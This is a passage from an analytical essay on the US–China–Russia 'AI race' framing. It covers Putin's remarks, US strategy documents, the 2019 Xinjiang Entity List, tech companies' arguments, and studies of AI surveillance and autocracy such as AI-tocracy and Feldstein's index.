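The remark shows that Putin considered AI important, or wanted Russian teenagers to think so. He gave no argument for his claim about AI and power, so the remark is not evidence that the claim was true. It is not evidence of Russia's AI capabilities either. At the time, Quartz described the country as skilled in technological propaganda but with "little presence in mainstream AI research".

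The spending figures support that judgement. Bendett estimated Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at about 700 million roubles, or $12.5 million. He expected private investment to reach perhaps $500 million by 2020, still a fraction of what American and Chinese companies were spending. *Weapons of the Weak* (2018), from the Washington think tank Brookings, compared the $12.5 million with the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon spent each year on unclassified research into AI and related fields. The Pentagon figure is nearly 600 times as large, though the two don't measure quite the same thing.

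Brookings also compared Russia's spending with a Chinese plan to "invest $150 billion through 2030". That number looks like the State Council's target for the output of China's core AI industry, which was not a budget. The comparison is therefore unreliable, though a correct one would hardly have shown Russia matching China. Russia's economy made up less than 2 percent of world output, against 15 percent for China and 24 percent for the United States.

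Russian officials knew their country was behind in AI. TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* reported that in May 2019 a deputy prime minister told Putin a federal AI project might receive about 90 billion roubles over six years. If approved, the funding would be about twenty times Bendett's annual figure, but still only $1.3 billion in total.

Putin signed Russia's national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. The strategy, translated by CSET as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), claims "considerable potential" for international leadership. As evidence, it cites sources of talent rather than achievements in AI: good schooling in mathematics and physics, victories in student competitions, and a place in the world's top ten for publications in physics, mathematics and chemistry.

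The strategy called itself a necessary condition for Russia's "entry into the group of world leaders", implying that Russia was not yet in the group. It also complained that the few leaders of the world market were putting up barriers to keep others out. Putin had expressed much the same worry in Yaroslavl.

The previous month, Dear (2019) gave a bleaker outside assessment in *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?*, published in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He examined Russia's start-ups, supercomputers, electronics industry, education system and business climate, and judged the foundations for AI research to be "weak and weakening". He thought neither the small commercial software sector nor the state's laboratories could support the Kremlin's ambitions.

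Some critics blamed the political system. An opinion article in Defense One (2019) argued that corruption, insecure property rights and a pervasive security apparatus made Russia a hard place to innovate. Scientists want to work with colleagues abroad, but Moscow treats uncontrolled information as a threat and has traditionally restricted its flow across the border. On this account autocracy was a handicap in AI, whereas Ignatius had attributed China's speed to central command. Both could be right about the country they described, but if so, autocracy alone is a poor guide to how good a state will be at AI.

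There was a case for taking Russia's state-led approach seriously. The CNAS article pointed out that the internet and mobile telecommunications grew out of Pentagon-funded research, and that the Soviet Union had led the space race for a decade. These examples show that governments can start important technologies, but Russia in 2019 had neither an economy like America's to develop them nor the Soviet Union's resources.

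### Why Americans could still see a threat to democracy

Gregory Allen, who had written a report on AI and national security for Harvard's Belfer Center, argued that Russia's weakness in AI should not reassure anyone. He told Axios that Russia had never led in internet technology either, yet its hackers had knocked out much of Ukraine's power grid, got into American nuclear facilities and "brought chaos to the 2016 presidential election".

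Axios described how AI could make such attacks easier. Long-running computer break-ins, which at the time required many skilled people, could be automated, and the software would reach the black market. Any country would be able to buy precise long-range drones. Forged audio and video would become easy to make, which would suit a government already practised in deception. The French think tank Ifri (2020) found that Russia retained expertise in some niches and had handed much of its AI development to the armed forces and the defence industry, partly for use against stronger opponents.

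This is a good argument for taking Russia seriously, and it explains why Putin's remark, made less than a year after the 2016 election, could sound like a threat to democracy. But if a country far behind in AI can damage democracies with tools it buys or copies, leadership matters less than he claimed. An American lead would not stop such attacks, and better security for elections and power grids might do more to prevent them.

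Congress took the Russian threat to democracy seriously in its own right. In the Congress that began in 2019, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled *Undermining Democracy: Kremlin Tools of Malign Political Influence*. In AI policy, though, members tended to mention Russia together with China. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), a paper by the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House technology subcommittee, warned of "an authoritarian country such as Russia or China" overtaking the United States.

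The paper's figures on foreign investment in that passage are for China, whose spending on research and development had risen 200 percent between 2000 and 2015. Hurd and Kelly gave no comparable evidence that Russia might overtake another country. They worried about losing an advantage in cybersecurity, and argued that authoritarian governments had paid little attention to the ethics of AI in war. Their discussion of American leadership does not quote Putin. Grouping states by regime type made it possible to treat Russia, like China, as a contender for the lead because of its record of interference, despite its lack of AI.

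Putin eventually connected AI with a conflict over values. In November 2023 he complained that many systems trained on Western data reflected Western ethics and public policy "to which we object", the Associated Press reported. Two years later he described the need for Russian AI models as a matter of "value sovereignty", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*. Both times he was arguing that foreign systems should not dominate Russia.

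## The first Trump administration and the technology companies, 2017–2020

The Trump administration grouped Russia with China by regime type before members of Congress did. Its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) described the country's rivalries as "fundamentally political contests" between those who favour repressive systems and those who favour free societies. The strategy also discussed AI, but largely in other chapters and for other reasons. Over the next three years, officials linked AI to the contest between political systems, and technology companies and their critics used the argument for their own purposes.

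### From one strategy to the next

The main passage on AI research in the 2017 National Security Strategy is in the chapter on prosperity. It lists AI with gene editing, encryption and other technologies "critical to economic growth and security" and notes how fast the field is moving, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons". This is a mild claim about national power. The strategy proposed better recruitment, closer work with private companies and protection against theft, all of which a government could also have proposed if it were worried about a democratic competitor.

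The repression claim appears in a passage on propaganda. The White House wrote that China used data and AI to rate its citizens' loyalty to the state, and that the ratings determined "jobs and more". This was an overstatement, because the State Council had only proposed adding AI to a social credit system five months earlier. In 2017 that system consisted mainly of blacklists, many of them for people who had ignored court judgments, and scattered local trials.

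The 2017 National Security Strategy also accused China of spreading features of its authoritarian system, including surveillance, which is the spread claim without the link to AI. It came close to the outcome claim in saying that no "arc of history" guaranteed the victory of America's free system. But the contest it described between freedom and repression also included Iran, North Korea and jihadist groups, none of which was competing to lead in AI.

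A month later the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) put the rivalry claim more bluntly, saying that competition between states had replaced terrorism as the main concern of national security and that China and Russia wanted a world "consistent with their authoritarian model". The Pentagon explained this as a wish for a veto over other countries' economic, diplomatic and security decisions. A democracy could also want such a veto over its neighbours, so the word "authoritarian" adds little to the argument here. The *Summary* listed AI among the technologies that would let the United States win future wars, and warned that rivals could get these technologies too because many would come from commercial firms.

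In February 2019 the Department of Defense released a summary of its AI strategy that reused and altered a passage from the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The 2018 passage listed the consequences of failing to carry out the Pentagon's plans: less global influence, weaker alliances, poorer access to markets and obsolete equipment. The 2019 version, which lists the consequences of failing to adopt AI, drops global influence and adds "growing challenges to societies that have been built upon individual freedoms". The Pentagon thus tied the adoption of AI to the fortunes of free societies, but did not explain how one would affect the other. The closest it came was a passage saying that Chinese and Russian military AI raised questions about human rights and could destabilise the "free and open international order". Most of the document concerns maintenance, logistics, image analysis and a new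 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the work.

The American AI Initiative, which the president launched the day before that release, was milder. Trump (2019), in *Executive Order 13859*, called the United States the world leader in AI and told federal agencies to prioritize AI research, open up government data and train workers, but set aside no new money for this. The order names no rival country, only "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" that might try to acquire American technology. It gives one reason for leadership beyond wealth and security, which is that the United States could shape the development of AI around the world in line with "our Nation's values". The outcome claim needs some influence of this kind, because an American lead could hardly protect democracy abroad if the United States had no influence over how others used the technology. But American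 values could mean privacy, free enterprise or light regulation, and the order mentions civil liberties and the opening of foreign markets within a few lines.

### Kratsios and the "stark choice"

Michael Kratsios, who led technology policy at the White House, gave those values a more political meaning. In May 2019 the United States and other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, adopted common principles for AI. The White House quoted Kratsios as saying that "America and likeminded democracies" had made such a commitment for the first time. A month later the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. A government can endorse "human-centred" AI and still surveil its critics, so the principles were probably too general to distinguish democracies from autocracies,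 though the two may have agreed on more than Kratsios implied.

That November, as chief technology officer of the United States, Kratsios told a conference in Lisbon that Chinese control of technology would undermine the freedoms of "all citizens of the world" unless others acted, according to AP's *US Tech Official*. He was combining the claim that China uses technology for repression with a very broad claim about how far that repression would spread.

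Kratsios (2020), in *AI That Reflects American Values*, used the contrast with China to argue for a domestic policy, the administration's draft principles for regulating AI in the private sector. He cited "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere" as one reason people had begun to doubt that AI and freedom were compatible, alongside worries about privacy and large technology companies. He presented the principles as proof that the two were compatible. Under these principles, agencies were to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back innovation. China's conduct has little bearing on whether that was good advice, and an American who feared facial recognition at home might look at Xinjiang and want stricter rules.

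His boldest statement came during the pandemic, in a *Wall Street Journal* article whose opening the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that authoritarian regimes were twisting AI to violate rights, and that nations faced "a stark choice about what vision of artificial intelligence will prevail". His remedy was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which the G7 countries were about to launch with other democracies. His example of the abuse was the colour code that Chinese phone apps gave people to show whether they could go out or had to quarantine, which he called a type of social credit score. That description was a stretch in May 2020, when many governments were restricting movement to control infection. It looked less of one in June 2022, when officials in Henan province turned people's codes red to stop them protesting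 about frozen bank deposits.

Kratsios was still writing about which vision of AI would prevail, a narrower question than which political system would, but he had moved far from the 2017 strategy.

| Text | Power | Rivalry | Repression | Spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Surveillance, without AI | A contest of systems, without AI |
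| National Defense Strategy, 2018 | Yes, military | Yes | No | "Authoritarian model", without AI | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2019 | Yes, military | Yes | Hinted | No | Hinted |
| American AI Initiative, 2019 | Yes | Yes, unnamed rivals | No | No | No, but the leader shapes AI |
| Kratsios, 2019–2020 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Close to it |

The change was uneven. The executive order of February 2019 deals less with political systems than the strategy of December 2017 does, and officials were writing for different readers. A defence strategy has to justify weapons, while Kratsios was often addressing allies, who had more reason to join a partnership of democracies than a campaign for American primacy.

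### The Xinjiang listing of October 2019

On 7 October 2019 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) announced that it would add 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign bodies to which companies may not send American goods, software or technology without a licence. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, where the government was holding as many as a million Muslims in camps and watching many more. The other eight were companies. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu were leaders in facial recognition, iFlytek in speech recognition, and Hikvision and Dahua in surveillance cameras. The remaining two were Meiya Pico, which recovered data from seized devices, and a smaller firm called Yixin.

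The legal text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. By law, it can list organisations that act against the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States, and in this case it cited foreign policy. It found that the police were "engaging in" such activities and that the companies were "enabling" them, through their part in a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance". Officials would by default refuse licences for most goods, with exceptions for some items such as medical products.

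The US government had put the telecommunications company Huawei on the same list that May on national security grounds. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the Xinjiang listings were the first to use the list against companies over human rights. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to keep technologies "fostered in an environment of individual liberty and free enterprise" from being used to repress minorities. His argument depends only on the claim about repression, so it would hold even if China were far behind in AI or the United States had no wish to lead.

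The order also hurt several of China's most successful AI companies, and a government trying to slow Chinese AI could have listed many of the same companies. SenseTime was then the world's most valuable AI start-up, and Megvii was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. John Honovich, who ran the video surveillance research company IPVM, said that Hikvision and Dahua relied on American suppliers including Intel and Nvidia and that the effect on both companies would be "devastating" (Shepardson and Horwitz, 2019, *U.S. expands blacklist to include China's top AI startups*).

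The announcement's timing first raised suspicion about its motive, because American and Chinese negotiators were starting to prepare for high-level trade talks that week. A Commerce spokesman said the two were unrelated. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "sinister intentions" and denied any abuses. According to Fortune's *China Tells U.S. to 'Stay Tuned' for Retaliation* (2019), the White House had prepared sanctions on surveillance companies in May but held them back for the sake of the trade negotiations. It planned them again for June, to accompany Vice President Pence's speech on human rights on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, then postponed the speech so that Trump could secure a meeting with Xi Jinping.

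Trump later admitted to a similar trade-off over Treasury sanctions on Chinese officials connected to the camps. Axios' *Trump held off on Xinjiang sanctions for China trade deal* (2020) quoted him as saying he had not imposed them because "we were in the middle of a major trade deal".

This is good evidence that human rights ranked below trade, but weaker evidence that they were a pretext for the listing. If the listing had been a bargaining chip, Trump could have given it up in the trade deal he signed in January 2020, but the companies stayed on the list. By June 2020, Axios counted 21 Chinese government bodies and 16 companies under export restrictions over Xinjiang. It is also hard to explain the listing of the 20 police bodies as part of a race for AI. The order needed a majority vote but not a shared reason, and it probably had support both from officials who cared about Xinjiang and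 from officials who cared about Chinese competition.

A better complaint is that the bureau did not publish its evidence company by company, though the rule required "specific and articulable facts" about each organisation. Megvii said there were "no grounds" for its inclusion. It told reporters that it had earned nothing from Xinjiang in the first part of the year, and that Human Rights Watch had corrected a report implicating it. SenseTime pointed to its work on a code of AI ethics, which doesn't answer the charge. Outsiders could not tell from the order how much each company had done, and that matters more when the government making the accusation also wants its own firms to win.

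### Facebook, Google and the Pentagon

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before two Senate committees after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Asked about privacy rules, he supported special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said American companies still had to be free to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors" and others with different "regimes". He meant regimes of regulation, and his claim was about competition between companies. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a suggested answer to calls to break up Facebook, namely that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

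By October 2019, Mark Zuckerberg had added a point about political systems to his argument. In a speech at Georgetown University that month, he said that China was building an internet based on very different values and exporting that vision to other countries. He repeated the point to a House antitrust inquiry in July 2020. Facebook's interest had not changed, but the later argument gave Congress a reason other than profits to protect the company.

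In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to use AI to pick out objects in drone video, which the military was collecting faster than its analysts could watch. It was first used against the Islamic State. When Google's part in the project became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying the company "should not be in the business of war". Some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons but allowed other work for the military.

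The employees were objecting to drone warfare, which had little to do with China, but their critics soon pointed to Google's work in China. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing and, as the public learned in August 2018, was developing a censored search engine for the Chinese market. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military and did work with the American one. The accusation of double standards had some merit against executives who would accept Beijing's censorship but not a Pentagon contract, and much less against the employees, many of whom also protested against the search engine.

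In November 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told an audience from government and industry at an NSCAI conference that whichever nation harnessed AI first would have a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many years. He described China as a surveillance state, cited its treatment of the Uighurs, and criticised foreign companies whose technology or research was helping it. He said the real question was whether to let authoritarian governments dominate AI or whether industry and the military would work together to lead.

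There were other choices. An engineer could refuse to help either the Pentagon or the Chinese police, and a company could sell the Pentagon logistics software but no targeting systems, roughly as Google's principles allowed. Esper also argued that Beijing could coerce its companies and universities into helping. If so, American companies' freedom to refuse put the US military at a disadvantage, but it was also one of the freedoms he wanted AI to defend. He tried to persuade the companies to help, which was at least consistent with the values he was appealing to.

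### Who gained from the argument

In their 2025 review of the AI cold war story, He and Heeks set out the charge that it served commercial interests. There was plenty of evidence for this. Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition as an argument against regulation and break-up. In July 2019 Peter Thiel, a Facebook director, accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not with the American one. Thiel had also co-founded Palantir, a data company that competed for defence contracts and later worked on Maven.

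But companies' interests differed. American suppliers made money from the companies on the Entity List, and shares in Ambarella, which sold chips for Hikvision's cameras, fell 12 percent after the announcement, Shepardson and Horwitz reported. Google lost standing in Washington because it had tried to return to China. The idea of a contest between democracy and autocracy helped firms that wanted defence contracts or protection from regulators, and hurt those that wanted Chinese customers. Commercial interest therefore better explains who repeated this idea than why officials believed it.

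Zuckerberg's interest in the outcome did not make his argument wrong, and parts of it can be checked. Chinese companies were serious competitors, as the spread of the video app TikTok soon showed. His warning about face recognition now looks weaker. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its own face recognition system, citing public concern, and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. That was an odd choice if the feature had been important to America's position against China. Esper was right about the repression in Xinjiang, but it did not show that the first country to master military AI would keep its advantage for years.

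### Regimes and "a really different civilization"

In April 2019 Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, described the rivalry with China as "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". She said the Cold War had been a fight within the "Western family" and that China was the first great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". She was speaking about China policy as a whole rather than AI. Critics pointed out that Japan had fought the United States in the Second World War, and that the Chinese Communist Party took its ideology from Karl Marx, a German philosopher.

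Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that the story of an AI arms race with China is racialised. She says it draws on the idea of a clash of civilisations and on the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of Asia as an alien and rising threat. If she is right, Skinner's remark was less unusual than it seemed.

A framing about regimes should escape this charge, because governments can change and ancestry doesn't determine them. Taiwan, whose people mostly speak Chinese, is on the democratic side with Japan and South Korea, and Russia is on the autocratic side. Uighurs and Chinese dissidents have made many of the same accusations against Beijing as American officials have. On this view, the right response to Skinner is to talk more carefully about the Communist Party and to stop talking about civilisation.

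Officials did not always distinguish democracy from the West. In September 2020 Kratsios said that democracies had to lead if "Western values" were to be "baked into the technologies of the future" (Democracy Digest, 2020). The phrase fits Japan badly, and using it concedes the Chinese Communist Party's argument that political freedom is foreign to China. American alarm over Japan in the 1980s also complicates the framing of rivalry as democracy against autocracy, because it shows that Americans could see an Asian democracy as a threat. But Americans worried about West Germany too, which suggests that race was not the whole explanation.

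Whether talking about regimes avoids the charge or disguises it depends on how the people who talk this way treat other cases. People who object to autocracy should also object when Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates buys surveillance technology, including from American or Israeli companies. All 28 organisations on the October 2019 list were Chinese. The Biden administration applied the standard more widely in November 2021, when it listed the Israeli firm NSO Group, whose customers had used its spyware against journalists and activists.

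In its 2017 strategy, the White House said it would consider restrictions on science students from "designated countries" to stop technology reaching competitors. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage, which led to several failed prosecutions of scientists of Chinese origin. The department ended the programme in February 2022, saying that it had created a harmful perception of bias. A policy really based on countries' political systems would have had a reason to welcome Chinese students, some of whom may have left partly to get away from the government in Beijing.

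## The argument that AI strengthens and spreads autocracy

In 2018 several writers argued that AI would help autocracies control their people, might also make them richer, and would give other governments a model to copy. Officials who wanted to judge China by its political system needed an argument like this. They had to explain why that system mattered for AI in particular, since democracy had survived autocrats' use of telephones, radio and computers.

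### Wright and Freedom House

In July 2018 the neuroscientist Nicholas Wright published *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* in Foreign Affairs. He began with a common belief among political theorists that a government could either repress its people and stay poor or free them and grow rich. Wright thought AI might remove the need to choose. Censors could block political discussion while letting through the information the economy needed. Software could combine tax returns, medical files, bank statements and camera footage to predict who might cause trouble. People who knew this would censor themselves, as East Germans had under the Stasi, the secret police. With enough data, officials might even plan an economy without the clumsiness of earlier central planning.

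Wright predicted that the struggle between liberal democracy and digital authoritarianism would define the twenty-first century, much as the contest with fascism and communism had defined the twentieth. He thought governments might spend decades trying digital authoritarianism if they found it plausible, though he did not promise that it would work.

Wright's argument falls short of the outcome claim because he forecast a contest without predicting who would win. He was fairly hopeful about democracies because he expected countries with strong traditions of liberty to use the technology differently. He first recommended that democracies limit their own surveillance and break up the technology giants, the opposite of what Facebook wanted from Congress. That October he repeated his case in a talk for NSI, a company that does research for the US Defense Department, and urged the United States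 to set an example for other nations.

Some of Wright's evidence was thin. China's internal security budget had risen 12 percent in a year to at least $196 billion, and he thought new data platforms "probably" explained much of the increase. He also described social credit as a single grade for every citizen, a system the government had not built.

Freedom House, an American group that rates countries on their liberties, put more weight on the claim that AI spreads autocracy in its autumn 2018 report. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018) summarised the group's survey of 65 countries, home to 87 percent of the world's internet users. Chinese officials had held seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of these countries, and Chinese companies were supplying 18 of them with surveillance systems that used AI and face recognition. One Chinese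 company, CloudWalk, had agreed to build a national face database for Zimbabwe. In return, Zimbabwe would send CloudWalk biometric data on millions of people to help the company's software recognise darker skin.

China's foreign ministry called Freedom House's claims "without basis" and accused the organization of ulterior motives, DW reported. Asia Times (2018) noted that Freedom House received money from the US government. That funding is a reason to verify its work, and most of the individual facts are easy to check.

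The larger difficulty is that little of the evidence concerned AI. Most of the abuses Shahbaz described were arrests, new laws, blocked websites and internet shutdowns. India, a democracy, led the world in shutdowns, with more than 100 in 2018. The case for Chinese influence often rested on the order of events. For example, Vietnamese officials attended a Chinese training in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. But Vietnam's one-party government had censored the internet for years and could have copied the published law without the training.

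Malaysia is a counterexample. Wright cited the Chinese firm Yitu's sale of face recognition cameras to Malaysian law enforcement in early 2018 as a sign that Beijing was exporting its model. That May, as Shahbaz noted, Malaysians voted out a government that had tried to sway the election with a law against fake news.

### Harari on the handicap of central rule

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) made a bolder argument in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, published in The Atlantic in October. He treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. He argued that in the twentieth century nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well, and that this was one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

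This is true, but central planners also suffered because much of their information was false. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests because they were afraid to report the real figures. The state took grain based on those reports, and millions of people starved. A faster computer in Beijing would have processed the same false numbers. Autocrats also hold back growth by seizing successful businesses and blocking changes that threaten their power, and better data processing does not prevent either.

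Harari then argued that AI makes it possible to process enormous amounts of information in one place, and that machine learning improves with more information. He expected a database with everything about a billion people to produce much better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. More data usually helps, but each addition tends to help less than the one before, and the data have to suit the task. China's lead in data did not put it ahead overall in Ding's index.

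In his article, Wright expected people who knew that software was judging them to imitate a "responsible" citizen. If they do, the data will show how people behave when watched, and the government may learn less about what they really think.

Harari also assumed that autocracies would gain most from central databases because they could ignore privacy. A government that ordered everyone to have their DNA sequenced, he wrote, would have an immense advantage in medical research. Autocrats do face fewer legal obstacles, but democracies can build very large databases too. India's identity system, Aadhaar, holds data on more than 1.1 billion people. Harari's main example of near-total surveillance was Israel's monitoring of Palestinians in the occupied West Bank, and he counted Israel as a democracy. A system that collects a great deal of information can still misinterpret it. In 2017, Israeli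 forces in the West Bank arrested a labourer because Facebook's software had mistranslated his "good morning" as "hurt them".

Harari concluded that the concentration of information, once the main handicap of autocracies, "may become their decisive advantage". His argument supports the weaker conclusion that AI probably makes it easier to rule from the centre. A ruler whose subordinates hide bad news still has a handicap, even with excellent software.

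### What the records from Xinjiang show

No government came closer to building the system Wright described than China's did in Xinjiang. From 2016 the authorities filled the region with small police stations, checkpoints and cameras, many with face recognition. They collected fingerprints, iris scans and DNA, and searched phones for forbidden software. A database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined these records and sent police the names of people to investigate.

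Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that connected police to the platform and published an analysis of its code in May 2019. Officials typed in much of the information themselves during home visits and at checkpoints. The app directed them to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their front door or had any of 51 suspect network tools on their phones, including WhatsApp. Many of these instructions were simple if-then rules that required no machine learning.

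In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of leaked classified documents. According to one police bulletin, the platform identified 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang during a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications.

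In December 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. One woman was flagged for a link to a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

Another leaked document, the Karakax List, shows officials playing a larger role. It covers several hundred detainees from one county and records how local officials judged their prayers, veils and beards, number of children, and relatives' conduct. The officials then recommended whether to release each detainee.

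Software let the police in Xinjiang check far more people, far more quickly, than they could have with paper files. But officials chose the rules, collected much of the data and decided whom to lock up. The region also advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year after August 2016. The records are strong evidence that a government used AI and large databases for repression, but weaker evidence that AI made the repression possible, since the campaign also depended on an enormous police force and a political decision to detain people for ordinary religious practice.

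### Face recognition and protest in the rest of China

The authorities in Xinjiang used so many methods at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure the effect of face recognition across China. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, nearly three million government contracts, and the software releases of 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms.

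They found that police bought face recognition software in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how far values typically stray from the average. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

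Whether the purchases reduced protest is harder to establish. Places that expect trouble buy more of the technology, so a simple comparison might suggest that face recognition causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which police cannot control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helps determine whether people also protest in a given place. They used 18 weather measures to predict unrest, and then estimated an equation that in simplified form reads:

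Unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (weather × AI stock) + controls

"AI stock" is the face recognition that the local police had bought by the end of the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest expected from the weather. If the technology helps police prevent protests, *c* should be negative. In the main version, *b* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23, so an extra standard deviation of AI stock reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where police had built up both AI and cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

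The design is clever, but the estimate is imprecise. In two of the four versions, the result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. The police also chose how much to buy, and a force that buys face recognition may be improving its methods in other ways. The economists looked for signs that past unrest or the ambitions of local leaders explained the pattern, and found none.

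The records of unrest come from news reports, so if police became better at keeping protests out of the news, they would appear to have prevented them. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang. Its results therefore apply more to ordinary policing in China than to the campaign in Xinjiang, the harshest in the country.

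The other half of *AI-tocracy* examines whether repression helps AI companies. It counts police contracts as politically motivated if they came from prefectures where unrest had recently been above the median. Firms whose first government contract was of this kind released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Some of the new products were for commercial customers such as shops, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. The likely reason is that police contracts provide money and also surveillance footage, which companies can use to train software for other customers.

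This supports a narrow version of Harari's point about data. But police contracts in calmer places also led to more commercial software, which suggests that companies benefit from police data and money whether or not police are worried about protests. The products were mostly modest improvements, and street footage is much more useful for recognising faces than for many other kinds of AI. Beraja and colleagues say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's stability, nor do they think its AI comes mainly from repression.

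### Who uses surveillance AI and who sells it

To test the claim that AI spreads autocracy, researchers needed to know which countries had AI surveillance technology and where they had bought it. Steven Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made an early count. In an index that the Carnegie Endowment (2019) published that September, he found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. He counted face recognition, data-driven policing and "smart city" systems that link large numbers of cameras and sensors.

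| Type of government | Share using AI surveillance, 2019 (%) |
|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 51 |
| Electoral or illiberal democracies | 41 |
| Electoral or competitive autocracies | 41 |
| Closed autocracies | 37 |

Feldstein found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32. The NSCAI later used his figures, but they do not support a simple division between democracies and autocracies. He called regime type "a poor predictor" of which countries would adopt the technology. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders used it. However, he found that autocratic and semi-autocratic governments were more prone to abuse it.

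The index records only whether a country had the technology, so a democracy with one small system counts as much as China. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* objected that this hid how much more China used such systems than Western democracies did, and said Feldstein had misidentified the key companies in some countries. Feldstein revised parts of the work in response. He had warned that the index did not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance and that a company like Huawei had reason to exaggerate its sales.

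Feldstein (2022) updated the count in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* and found 97 countries with the technology, 52 of them democracies. The increase may partly reflect a broader definition, because he now included automated monitoring of social media.

Feldstein also found that many governments had gained little from the tools. The Pakistani city of Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next several years. People he interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". Earlier limits on political freedom were a strong warning sign of abuse. This suggests that imported tools are more likely to reinforce existing repression than to introduce it, although a government that is already weakening its courts could use them to go further.

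Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*, started from Feldstein's sources and compiled a much larger count of sales. Their 2025 paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States. At a 2022 CSIS event, *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, Yang had said that half the world's face recognition deals came from China. In the later data, China's share is about 15 percent.

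The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Source of imports | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much overall, partly because they are richer. But after accounting for wealth and distance, and comparing the AI deals with China's trade in other advanced goods, the economists estimated that China's AI exports were tilted towards weak democracies and autocracies by about 22 percentage points, while the American tilt was close to zero. This is good evidence of a pattern in the market, though the count relies heavily on company announcements and includes prices for only about 5 percent of the deals.

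Weak democracies and autocracies, unlike strong democracies, were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. These purchases came as the importing countries' elections and other political institutions were getting worse. Interest.co.nz introduced an opinion article by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman by saying that Chinese exports "are eroding democratic institutions". In the paper, Beraja and colleagues say only that the imports "coincide with" the decline and that China may be exporting its surveillance state. A government that fears protests might buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, but it might have harassed the opposition even without the cameras.

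### Lind's "smart authoritarianism"

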